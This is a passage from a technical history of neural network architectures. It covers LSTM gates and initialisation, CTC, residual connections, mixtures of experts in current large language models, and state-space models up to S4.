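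Jozefowicz and colleagues stress that addition does not let a network compute anything new, and only makes it easier to train. Addition also has a drawback, because the 1994 theorem applies to every architecture. A cell that preserves its gradient cannot store information in a stable state, and it preserves small errors just as well as the signal.

### The forget gate and its starting value

The 1997 LSTM cell had no forget gate, so it could add to its content but not clear it. This did no harm as long as a programmer reset the cells at the end of every sequence. On a continuous stream with no marked ends, the content can grow without limit, until tanh(cₜ) saturates and the output barely responds to new input. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the forget gate to fix this in *Learning to Forget* (2000). They turned several standard test problems into continuous streams. All the existing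 algorithms, including the original LSTM, failed on these versions, but LSTM with forget gates solved them easily.

The forget gate partly brings back the vanishing gradient problem. *LSTM with Working Memory* (2016) notes that the content of a cell with a forget gate decays exponentially, which the original design had avoided. How fast it decays at the start of training depends on the gate's initial bias. With small random weights and no bias, the gate starts near σ(0) = 0.5, and after 20 steps the cell retains 0.5²⁰, or about one millionth, of its content and gradient. With an initial bias of 1, the gate starts near σ(1) = 0.73, and the cell retains 0.73²⁰, or about 0.2%, roughly two thousand times as much.

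Gers and his colleagues had already recommended a positive bias for the forget gate in 2000. Fifteen years later, Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many practitioners had never heard of it, and they measured its effect on several tasks. In one, the network read two numbers mixed with meaningless letters and wrote out their sum or difference. In another, it predicted the next character of nested XML tags, which required remembering which tags were open. In a third, it predicted the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with about a million words. Results on this task are given as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. They also tested the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified LSTM from 2014 in which a single gate replaces the input and forget gates.

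| Network | Arithmetic, % correct | XML, % correct | Penn Treebank, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 29.5 | 32.1 | 97.7 |
| LSTM without forget gate | 29.3 | 23.4 | 100.8 |
| LSTM | 89.2 | 42.5 | 81.4 |
| LSTM with forget bias of 1 | 90.2 | 44.4 | 79.8 |
| GRU | 89.6 | 46.0 | 91.7 |

Jozefowicz and colleagues conclude that adding a bias to the forget gate closes the gap between the LSTM and the GRU, but their results show this only for arithmetic. On XML the bias closes about half of the gap, and on the Penn Treebank the LSTM was ahead without it. The improvement is small given how much the memory decays without the bias, probably because training soon moves the gates away from their starting values. Removing the forget gate has a far larger effect. Without the gate, the LSTM does no better than a plain recurrent network at arithmetic and does worse at XML. The team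 carried the network's state over from one stretch of training data to the next, the situation Gers and colleagues had warned about. Jozefowicz and colleagues call the gate relatively unimportant for language, which fits their smaller models, but removing it raised the perplexity of the larger models in the table by 19.

A bias of 1 is still too low for very long gaps, since it leaves less than one part in ten trillion of the stored signal after 100 steps. In 2018, Corentin Tallec and Yann Ollivier proposed a better rule called chrono initialisation, which gives each cell a different starting bias so that the cells' memories span the whole range of delays in the task. Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026), in *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, compared the two rules in 720 training runs with small LSTMs and GRUs. All 360 runs with chrono initialisation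 learned their task within 5,000 updates. When the LSTM had to add two marked numbers from a sequence of 200, none of the five runs with a bias of 1 and no added noise succeeded within 5,000 updates, though all five did within 20,000. Kholodniak and Prokhorov chose artificial tasks and lengths that are hard to learn with the usual settings, so the contrast is little evidence about ordinary text. But an experimenter who stops at 5,000 updates could reject a design that works.

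### Training without alignment

To train an LSTM on speech, researchers first needed a label for every hundredth of a second of a recording, but a transcript does not show when each sound begins. In 2006 Graves and three colleagues in Schmidhuber's circle removed the need for these labels with connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

At every step the network outputs a probability for each letter and for a blank, which means "no new letter". A path picks one symbol per step. To turn a path into text, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, "cc-aa-t" and "-c-a-tt" both become "cat", and the double l in "hello" is kept only if a blank separates the two l's. Training raises the total probability of all the paths that yield the right text. For the text "a" in two steps, the paths are "aa", "a-" and "-a". If the network gives "a" a probability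 of 0.6 at the first step and 0.5 at the second, and the rest to the blank, the three paths have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8 for the text.

A ten-letter word spread over 100 steps has more than a billion trillion paths, but many of them share their beginnings, so a program can add them up one step at a time without listing them. Because the total changes smoothly with the network's outputs, backpropagation can start from it.

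The 2006 paper tested CTC on TIMIT, a collection of recorded American English sentences. The hidden Markov model, the standard method of the time, treats speech as a chain of hidden states that each tend to produce certain sounds. It got 35.2% of the speech sounds wrong. LSTMs that relied on such a model for alignment got between 31.6% and 33.8% wrong. An LSTM with CTC was a simpler system and got 30.5% wrong.

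### Handwriting, speech and translation

Handwriting recognition has the same alignment problem, and LSTM's lead there was much larger. Graves and his colleagues reported in 2009 that LSTM with CTC recognised 79.7% of the words in lines of English recorded as pen movements, compared with 65.0% for a hidden Markov model. On scanned lines, LSTM recognised 74.1% and the hidden Markov model 64.5%. That year their networks also won the three contests, for Arabic, French and Persian script, that mark the end of LSTM's 12-year delay.

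Neither GPUs nor a huge dataset can explain this win. The pen-movement collection has 5,355 lines for training in the split that Greff and colleagues used. But ordinary processors had become much faster. In 2015, Greff and colleagues' runs on this and two other tasks averaged 24 hours on one processor. If compute becomes ten times cheaper every five years, as Schmidhuber estimates, such a run on equally priced hardware would have taken about 16 days in 2009 and 11 years in 1997. This calculation is crude, and smaller networks would have needed less time, but it suggests that the handwriting results were out of reach in 1997 even for someone who had all the later components. By about 2006 both the components and sufficient computing power existed, and the contest wins followed within three years. If neglect contributed to the delay, it did so before then. The forget gate, the exact gradient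 and CTC all came from Schmidhuber's own circle, which suggests that hardly anyone else was trying to improve the design.

In 2013 Graves, by then in Toronto, worked with Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Geoffrey Hinton on speech recognition networks with several LSTM layers. They reached an error of 17.7% on TIMIT, when the best earlier networks had about 20%. The 2006 test distinguished more kinds of sound, so its figures are not comparable. Going from one layer to five reduced the error from 23.9% to 18.4%. A three-layer LSTM network had an error of 18.6%, while a plain recurrent network with the same depth and about as many weights had an error of 37.6%. The team may have tuned the plain network less, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 19 points. In 2015 Google reported that an LSTM had cut transcription errors in Google Voice by 49%.

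Translation needed large datasets and GPUs. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained one LSTM to read an English sentence and another to write the French translation from the first one's final state. They used 12 million pairs of sentences, and training took about ten days on eight GPUs. Five such networks together scored 34.8 on BLEU, a scale up to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A standard phrase-based system scored 33.3, and the best system on this test scored 37.0. The result also depended on feeding in the English sentence backwards, which placed its first words close to the first French words. This raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6, which suggests that LSTM still had trouble linking words that were far apart.

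In 2016, Google replaced the phrase-based system behind Google Translate with a stack of LSTM layers and an early form of attention. Human raters found 60% fewer errors on average across several language pairs. By 2017, Facebook was using LSTMs for about 4.5 billion translations a day. Schmidhuber told Serious Science that by the end of the decade the 1997 LSTM paper received more citations per year than any other computer science paper of the twentieth century.

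Larger LSTMs made better language models in these years, but they needed a form of dropout suited to recurrent networks. Dropout had helped AlexNet, but switching off parts of a recurrent network's state at every step erased its memory. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, applied dropout only to the connections between layers. Their best LSTM without dropout had 200 units per layer and a perplexity of 114.5 on the Penn Treebank. With dropout they could use 1,500 units per layer, and the perplexity fell to 78.4. On a billion-word dataset, *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) reports a perplexity of 54.1 for an LSTM with 512 units and 30.6 for one with two layers of 8,192 units.

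### The search for a better cell

LSTM's formulas look arbitrary, since nothing in the theory of vanishing gradients requires three gates, and by 2015 researchers had proposed dozens of changes. Greff and colleagues tested eight of them, one at a time, on speech, handwriting and Bach's chorales. They tried 200 random combinations of settings for each design on each task, a total of 5,400 runs that took almost 15 years of processor time. No change improved significantly on the standard cell. Removing the forget gate or the final hyperbolic tangent clearly hurt performance on all three tasks, but merging the input and forget gates did not. The learning rate, which sets the step size in gradient descent, explained more than two thirds of the differences between runs. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper and is not a disinterested judge of LSTM, but the comparison is fairer than most because every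 variant was tuned equally.

Because Greff and colleagues tested one change at a time, they did not try a cell with only a forget gate. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) points out this omission, combines such a cell with chrono initialisation, and reports better results than the standard LSTM on several benchmarks.

Jozefowicz and colleagues searched more widely, using a program that kept a list of the 100 best designs so far, starting from the LSTM and the GRU. The program repeatedly made random changes to one of them, such as swapping a multiplication for an addition, and discarded the result if it failed a simple memory test. About 1,000 of the 10,000 candidates passed, and the program tried an average of 220 settings on each. The three best designs all resembled the GRU, and none beat both the LSTM and the GRU under all conditions. The team concluded that much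 better architectures, if they exist, "are not trivial to find".

This conclusion holds for the small range of designs they searched. Every candidate had to pass a state of fixed size from one step to the next, so the program could not have found the transformer, which displaced the LSTM a few years later. The memory test also ran each new candidate with only one random choice of settings, so a good design with unlucky settings would have failed, although the program could try it again later.

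Some newer designs seemed to beat the LSTM in published results. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that the inventors had tuned these designs better than the LSTMs they compared them with. They tested the LSTM against two strong rivals: the recurrent highway network, which applies several gated layers within every step, and the NAS cell, which an automated search at Google had selected from thousands of candidates. An optimisation program tuned all three designs, using up to about 1,500 trials for a single model. The table gives perplexities for models with 24 to 28 million weights.

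| Design | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first. Melis and colleagues regard a difference of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead over the NAS cell on the Penn Treebank is real but small. On a third task, predicting single characters of Wikipedia, the LSTM and the recurrent highway network tied at 1.30 bits per character, but the team could run only about a tenth of the training that the highway network had originally received. They admit that their set-up may have favoured the LSTM. Even so, the 11-point change from tuning alone is more than twice the advantage reported for either newer design. Journals and conferences in these years must have accepted some improvements that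 were really differences in tuning effort, and a researcher who trusted the published ranking would have dropped the best of the three designs.

### From gates to residual networks

The trick of changing a memory by addition also works between the layers of a network that has no sequence to remember. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber published the highway network, in which a layer computes

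y = T(x) ⊙ H(x) + (1 − T(x)) ⊙ x

Here x is the layer's input, H(x) is what an ordinary layer would compute from it, and T(x) is a gate. When T is near 0, the layer passes its input forward and the gradient back unchanged. A negative initial bias starts T near 0, just as a positive one starts the LSTM's forget gate near 1. The team trained networks of up to 100 layers this way, but the deepest were no more accurate than those with about 20 layers.

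In December Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft published ResNet, whose layers compute y = F(x) + x, with no gate. They had found that an ordinary network of 34 layers misclassified more ImageNet photographs than one of 18 layers (28.5% against 27.9%). With the added x, the 34-layer network made fewer errors than the 18-layer one (25.0% against 27.9%). Networks of up to 152 layers won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.6%, less than a quarter of AlexNet's.

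ResNet is mathematically a highway network with open gates, provided that H(x) and x have separate gates. Kaiming He and his colleagues cited highway networks and the LSTM's gates in their paper, but they described the highway network as concurrent work and derived their own design from the problem of training error rising with depth. They also noted that highway networks had shown no gain in accuracy beyond 100 layers. Frank Rosenblatt had described shortcuts around layers in 1961, though most early shortcuts multiplied the input by weights instead of copying it.

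In an experiment published in 2016, the Microsoft team tested what the gates contribute by putting them back on the shortcuts of a 110-layer network that classified small photographs. With gates that started half open, the error rose from 6.6% to 12.9%, and with gates that started almost fully open it was 6.9%. A half-open gate at every layer repeatedly halves the signal, which soon disappears, as it would with a half-open forget gate in an LSTM. The result supports Schmidhuber's view that the open path, which LSTM had in 1997, is the essential part. But it also shows that leaving out the gates was an improvement, which Schmidhuber's group had not made.

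In 2016, Google's engineers brought ResNet's shortcut back to LSTMs. They found that plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well for translation up to four layers and barely at six, so they added each layer's input to its output and built Google Translate with eight layers. Transformers have the same shortcut around each layer.

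## Mixtures of experts, from 1991 to today's largest language models

An LSTM uses all its weights on every input, as did the first transformers, so doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the calculation per word. A mixture of experts can have more weights without a proportional increase in calculation, because it contains many small networks, called experts, and another network that selects a few of them for each input. The division into experts dates from 1991, but it had a different purpose then and saved no calculation.

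### The design of 1991

When backpropagation trains one network on several different subtasks, weight changes that help with one often spoil another. To reduce this interference, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, used a separate network for each subtask and trained a gating network to work out which expert suited which case. The gating network calculates a score sᵢ for each expert from the input. It turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and these weigh the experts' outputs oᵢ:

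pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

y = Σᵢ pᵢ oᵢ

Earlier versions minimised the error of the blended output y, which made the experts depend on each other. If the right answer is 1 and two equally weighted experts output 0.5 and 1.5, the blend is perfect although both experts are wrong. The 1991 paper compares each expert's own output with the right answer d:

E = −log Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

Gradient descent on this error raises the proportion of any expert that does better than average on a case, and adjusts that expert the most to fit the case. An expert that starts out slightly better on one kind of input therefore comes to specialise in it.

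The test was to distinguish four vowels using two resonant frequencies of the voice, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight experts and ordinary networks of similar size all classified 90% of the test vowels correctly. The mixtures needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for the ordinary networks. An informal rerun, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, did not reproduce the faster training, though its mixture was more accurate on average than a single network of the same size.

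*Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) used a harder version of the task, with ten vowels and 1,494 examples. Given only the two frequencies, mixtures misclassified 15.1% of new speakers' vowels, compared with 23.3% for single networks. In another version, the experts still received the frequencies, but the gating network received only a code for each speaker. In a typical run, the gating network assigned 84% of the men to one expert and 87% of the children to another, although the codes contained no information about sex or age.

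These mixtures computed every expert's output for every input. They had only a few thousand weights in total, so there was little reason to skip any experts.

### Running only the highest-scoring experts

In 2013 David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever used mixtures of experts as layers inside a deeper network, and suggested in their conclusion that most of the experts could stay switched off. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues did this at scale in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Their program keeps the k highest gate scores and sets the others to minus infinity, which gives the experts with those other scores a proportion of exactly zero, so the computer can skip them. It selects experts again for each token (a word or a piece of a word).

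A layer might have eight experts, two of them active for each token, and take a list of 1,000 numbers as input. If each expert has one hidden layer of 4,000 units, it has 1,000 × 4,000 + 4,000 × 1,000 = 8 million weights, and the eight together have 64 million. The gating network adds only 8,000. If the two highest scores for a token are 2 for expert 3 and 1 for expert 6, the formula for the proportions turns these into 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is 0.73 times expert 3's output plus 0.27 times expert 6's. The computer uses 16 million of the 64 million expert weights for this token, and may use a different pair of experts for the next.

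In a complete model, the share of weights used per token is somewhat higher, because every token also passes through the attention layers. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it has 47 billion weights and uses about 13 billion per token. The other 34 billion belong to the six idle experts, so each expert has about 5.7 billion weights across all layers, and the shared parts have about 1.7 billion. The design reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may pass through any of the experts.

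### Experts that are never chosen

In the 1991 vowel test, all but two or three experts ended up with proportions near zero. Nowlan and Hinton saw this as an advantage, because it removed surplus weights that a small dataset could not have trained well. In a large model, the same imbalance wastes most of the memory, and sparse selection makes the imbalance worse. An expert that the gate never selects gets no training, while frequently selected experts improve and receive still more tokens.

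Shazeer and colleagues countered this with a balancing loss, a penalty that training minimises along with the prediction error. In their test on a model with 256 experts, the penalty cut the busiest expert's load from 17.8 times the average to 1.1 times and lowered the model's perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6. An LSTM with the same amount of calculation had a perplexity of about 45, so nearly half of the model's improvement over the LSTM depended on balancing.

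Google's Switch Transformer of 2021 uses a simpler penalty, which most explanations of the method now start from. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, define it as

L = α N Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ the average proportion that the gate gives to it, and α a small constant (0.01 in their models). With two experts and an even split, the sum times N is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If one expert gets 80% of the tokens at an average proportion of 0.7, it rises to 2 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 1.24. The fractions fᵢ have no useful gradient because a token either goes to an expert or does not. The proportions Pᵢ do have one, and it is largest for the busiest expert, so training lowers that expert's scores most.

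A strong penalty can interfere with the main task, and some developers now rely on it less. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, keeps only a slight penalty. Most of the balancing comes from an offset added to each expert's score during selection, which the training program raises or lowers according to the expert's load. In the first few layers, a fixed formula replaces the learned gate and assigns experts by the token's identity.

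### Traffic between chips

A GPU is efficient when it loads a weight once and uses it on many tokens. If 1,024 tokens reach a layer with 256 experts and each token uses four, an expert gets 16 tokens on average, too few to justify loading its weights. Shazeer and colleagues therefore kept only one copy of each expert, on one GPU, and sent it tokens from all the other GPUs. With 32 GPUs working on 1,024 tokens each, every expert gets about 512.

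The tokens must now travel between chips, and a cluster of GPUs can calculate thousands of times faster than its network can move data. To compensate, the team gave each expert a hidden layer of thousands of units, because a larger layer does more calculation for each number transmitted.

Google's own chips also required the size of every batch to be known in advance. The Switch Transformer therefore gives each expert a fixed number of places for tokens, for example 20 where an even split would need 16. Tokens that don't fit skip the layer through the same kind of shortcut used in ResNet. When tokens were well balanced across the experts, typically less than 1% of them skipped the layer.

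### The results of 2017 and 2021

Shazeer and colleagues put their expert layer between two LSTM layers. On the billion-word dataset, the best earlier LSTM had a perplexity of 34.7 after ten passes and needed 151 million multiplications per word, not counting the output layer. A model with 4,096 experts and 4.3 billion weights reached 34.1 with 8.9 million multiplications per word. That is a 17-fold reduction, but GPU time fell only about eightfold, partly because the GPUs ran less efficiently. A bigger version, with nearly as much calculation as the old LSTM, reached 28.0. In translation from English to French, a mixture scored 40.6 on BLEU, against 39.2 for Google's standard LSTM system, with 40% of the calculation per step.

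The advantage grew with the amount of data. On a billion words, adding experts helped little once they had more than a billion weights in total. On 100 billion words of news, perplexity kept falling up to 68 billion weights, where it was 39% lower than that of an LSTM that used the same amount of computation.

Shazeer's team had guessed that a gate could learn only by comparing at least two experts. The Switch Transformer sends each token to only one expert and works well. With 64 experts, it matched T5-Base in a seventh of the training time. T5-Base is an ordinary ("dense") Google transformer that does the same amount of computation per token. A later estimate of the typical gain in compute efficiency is much lower, about a factor of two.

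The largest Switch model had 1.6 trillion weights, but it scored 87.7 on a reading comprehension test, below the 89.6 of another Switch model that had a quarter as many weights and used about ten times as much computation per token. Additional weights evidently cannot fully replace computation. Fedus and colleagues also found that their models' gains carried over better to factual questions than to reasoning.

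### Adoption in current models

By 2025, the design had become standard among the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The largest members of Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss families, all from that year, are mixtures of experts. So is Kimi K2, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Chen reports its size, from the company's blog, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. The model's July 2026 successor, described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, is nearly three times as large.

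| Model | Release | Total weights | Used per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

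The newer models have many more experts, each relatively smaller. Mixtral can use any of 28 pairs of experts in each layer. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, which allows more than 10³³ combinations, and adds two shared experts that process every token.

Counts of active weights depend on which parts of the model are counted. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives 3.31 billion for a model with 31.7 billion weights, or 3.75 billion including the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

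Most companies that keep their weights closed do not disclose their architectures either. Google is a partial exception, as it has described its 2025 Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixtures of experts. Open-weight models are therefore good evidence of what their developers choose, but weaker evidence of what the rest of the industry uses.

### Would sparse experts have helped in the 1990s?

The 2017 results came 26 years after the 1991 paper and four years after the 2013 suggestion to switch most experts off.

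A competent programmer could probably have built a small sparse mixture of experts in 1992. The hardware of the 1990s would have posed fewer difficulties than that of 2017, because a workstation with one processor has no traffic between chips and can skip an idle expert without losing efficiency. The balancing loss needed no new mathematics. Jacobs had already experimented with penalties on the gate in 1990, though to encourage the use of a single expert.

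Sparse selection would have been of little use, at least for the tasks people had then. The mixture whose size Nowlan and Hinton give had just under 3,600 weights. One training pass through 1,494 examples takes roughly 16 million multiplications, which took a couple of seconds on a workstation of the time, so sparse selection could have saved at most a couple of seconds per pass.

On larger tasks the main obstacle was a shortage of data. LeCun's 1989 digit network succeeded because weight sharing let it use each weight more than six times per image on average. A sparse mixture instead leaves most of its weights unused on any one token, and Kimi K3 stores 27 weights for each one it uses. This makes sense when training text is nearly unlimited and computation is expensive, but with only a few thousand digits, extra weights would mostly have memorised the examples. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*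 (2026) finds that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data, and the 1989 network went through its digits 23 times. Even in 2017, Shazeer and colleagues' multilingual translation model did worse from English to Korean than the LSTM model it was compared with, apparently because training had repeated a small set of examples too often.

Text was the most likely exception, since collections of 100 million words existed by the mid-1990s. But the standard language models of the time were tables of how often short word sequences occurred. These tables already held millions of numbers, and processing each word took very little computation because only a few of them had to be looked up. A sparse neural network would have had to outperform these tables, using computers that could barely train a small dense network.

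Better-informed researchers could therefore have avoided only perhaps four years of the delay before 2017, since the billion-word dataset appeared in 2013, when suitable GPUs were on sale. Acceptance took longer. Most leading language models stayed dense until about 2023, which Fedus and colleagues attribute to the success of dense models as well as to complexity, unstable training and communication overhead. They had found that as few as two experts improved a model small enough for an ordinary GPU, so a laboratory could have tested the idea cheaply. But their second-largest model sometimes became unstable in training, and a company about to spend millions on a single run had good reason to prefer a familiar dense design.

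## State-space models, from control theory of 1960 to Mamba

Mixtures of experts reduce the computation needed for each token, but attention still requires a lot of computation on long texts. Recurrent networks avoid this problem, and one of the designs that brought them back into large language models was developed from equations that control engineers have used since about 1960.

### The state equations

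To steer a rocket or regulate a furnace, an engineer has to predict how it will respond to thrust or fuel. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-born American engineer, made one way of writing such predictions central to control theory:

x′(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + D u(t)

Here u is the input, y is the output, and x is the state, a list of numbers that contains everything about the past that affects the future. (In the LSTM formulas, x stood for the input.) The first equation gives the rate at which the state changes. The matrix A determines how the state changes without input, and B determines how the input alters it. The second equation computes the output from the state and the input. For a rocket, the state could be its position and velocity, and an engineer takes A from the laws of motion. In a neural network, the equations form one layer, u is a sequence of data, and backpropagation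 adjusts the matrices like any other weights.

Text and digital sound come in separate steps, so a program has to convert the continuous-time equations. A common method assumes that the input stays constant during each step of length Δ. Each step then multiplies the old state by exp(ΔA). A tank that loses half its water every hour has A = −0.693 per hour. With the same A, a one-hour step multiplies the state by 0.5 and a half-hour step multiplies it by 0.71.

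### One recurrence, three ways to compute it

The simplest example has a state of one number, which halves at every step and then takes in the next input:

xₖ = 0.5 xₖ₋₁ + uₖ

If the inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 2 and the state starts at 0, stepping through the sequence gives states of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 + 2 = 2.125.

The final state can also be computed directly from the inputs. Each input has halved once for every step since it arrived, so the weights from last to first are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the final state is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.125 = 2.125. The same weights produce every other state, for example 0 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 for the third. This is a convolution, as in an image network, except that the filter is as long as the sequence. With full matrices, the filter's weights are CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, where A and B are the matrices after conversion to discrete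 steps.

A convolution doesn't need the previous state to calculate the next one, so a GPU can calculate them all at once during training. Calculated directly, a convolution over 16,384 steps would take about 134 million multiplications per channel. The fast Fourier transform, an algorithm from 1965, reduces this to roughly a million. After training, the layer can run like a recurrent network again, calculating each new state from only the current state and the next input.

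A parallel scan reaches the same result by merging steps. Each step multiplies the state by a and then adds b, so two consecutive steps can be merged into one of the same form: (a₁, b₁) followed by (a₂, b₂) equals (a₁a₂, a₂b₁ + b₂). The four steps of the example are (0.5, 1), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 2). The first two merge into (0.25, 0.5) while, at the same time, the last two merge into (0.25, 2). Merging these results gives (0.0625, 2.125), which turns a starting state of 0 into 2.125. Doubling the sequence length adds only one round of merging, so 14 rounds are enough to find the final state after 16,384 steps, and about twice as many give all the states. Unlike convolution, the scan still works if a changes from step to step.

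Neither shortcut works for the LSTM, because its gates depend on the previous output through squashing functions, and two such steps cannot be combined into one step of the same form.

The mathematics of both shortcuts was old. Peter Kogge and Harold Stone published a parallel method for such recurrences in 1973. *Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons researchers had made little use of the link between recurrence and convolution. The link holds only for linear recurrences, and the popular recurrent networks were nonlinear. Convolution also saves no time if the program must first step through the recurrence to find the filter, as it must whenever training changes the state matrix.

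### A matrix that remembers

A state-space model remembers long inputs poorly unless its state matrix is well chosen. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) cites a test in which a state-space network was given MNIST digits one pixel at a time. It classified 60% of them correctly with a random state matrix and 98% with a specially derived one. Over hundreds of steps, the powers of a random matrix shrink to nothing or explode, a problem that plain recurrent networks share.

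The first suitable matrix came from research on models of nerve cells. Voelker, Kajić and Eliasmith derived linear equations whose state describes the input over a sliding window of time in *Legendre Memory Units* (2019). Their network handled dependencies across 100,000 steps and outperformed an LSTM of equal size at predicting a chaotic time series.

Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, turned this into a general theory. They asked how a short list of numbers can best summarise a growing history, and answered that the numbers should be the coefficients of the polynomial that fits the history most closely. In the version that weights the whole past equally, the update after the k-th input fₖ is

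cₖ₊₁ = (1 − A/k) cₖ + (1/k) B fₖ

With a single coefficient, A and B are both 1, and the formula computes a running average. After inputs of 4 and 8, the coefficient is 6, and an input of 9 changes it to (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 9 = 7. A second coefficient records whether the inputs have tended to rise or fall, and further ones record finer detail. The theory fixes every entry of A in advance, so the memory works before any training. A network built on this memory correctly classified 98.3% of MNIST digits from pixels fed in a scrambled order, more than one percentage point better than any earlier recurrent network.

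HiPPO theory also covers the gates of older networks. If a memory weights recent inputs more heavily and stores only one coefficient c, its update for an input f is (1 − Δ)c + Δf. Gu and colleagues show that this is the update of the GRU, a simplified LSTM, when the step size Δ depends on the input and the state. Gated networks keep a very crude summary of each of many features, while HiPPO keeps a detailed summary of one.

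### S4 and the cost of the filter

The new matrix worked, but training with it took too much memory and computation. In 2021 a single layer with 512 features needed 13 gigabytes of memory because the program stored the full state at every step and multiplied it by a full matrix each time.

To multiply repeatedly by the same matrix quickly, mathematicians usually change the coordinates so that the matrix becomes diagonal, with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. Raising the matrix to a power then only requires raising each diagonal number to that power. For the HiPPO matrix, however, this change of coordinates involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3), where N is the size of the state. With N = 64 that is about 10²⁵, and rounding errors ruin the result.

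S4, which Gu and colleagues published in 2021, avoids this problem. They noticed that the HiPPO matrix is the sum of a matrix that can be made diagonal without large numbers and a simple correction built from two lists of numbers. They calculated the filter's frequencies instead of the filter itself, which replaces the long chain of matrix powers with one matrix inverse. A standard formula accounts for the correction when computing that inverse. The 512-feature layer then needed 34 megabytes and ran 30 times faster.

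The main test was the Long Range Arena, a set of six tasks from 2020 with sequences of 1,000 to 16,000 steps. In ListOps, the model evaluates nested operations on lists of numbers. In Pathfinder, it reads an image pixel by pixel and decides whether a path connects two points. Path-X is the same task with 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels. Luna-256, a transformer variant for long sequences, had the best earlier average.

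| Task, % correct | Transformer | Luna-256 | S4, 2021 | S4, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.4 | 37.3 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Text | 64.3 | 64.6 | 76.0 | 86.8 |
| Retrieval | 57.5 | 79.3 | 87.1 | 90.9 |
| Image | 42.4 | 47.4 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| Pathfinder | 71.4 | 77.7 | 86.1 | 94.2 |
| Path-X | chance (50) | chance (50) | 88.1 | 96.4 |
| Average | 53.7 | 59.4 | 80.5 | 86.1 |

This was the first clear win for state-space networks by the measure used for the other designs, but the margin exaggerates the difference between the architectures. The retuned S4 is the same model with slightly different training settings, and the transformers were not retuned. In 2023 Ido Amos, Jonathan Berant and Ankit Gupta showed that ordinary transformers matched S4's published results when they were first trained to fill in missing parts of each task's own data.

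S4 did less well on language. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 20.95, compared with 20.51 for a transformer of the same size and 23.3 for the best earlier model without attention in the comparison. S4 generated text 60 times faster than the transformer.

### The diagonal shortcut

S4's complicated algorithm soon became unnecessary. If the state matrix is diagonal from the start, each number in the state develops separately and the filter is easy to calculate. In the published reviews of the paper on Legendre Memory Units (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer had asked what would happen with "a clever diagonal" matrix. Voelker and his colleagues tried the diagonal of their own matrix, and the network did no better than chance on the scrambled digits. The reviewer found this hard to believe and urged them to explain the result or find a way to make a diagonal matrix work.

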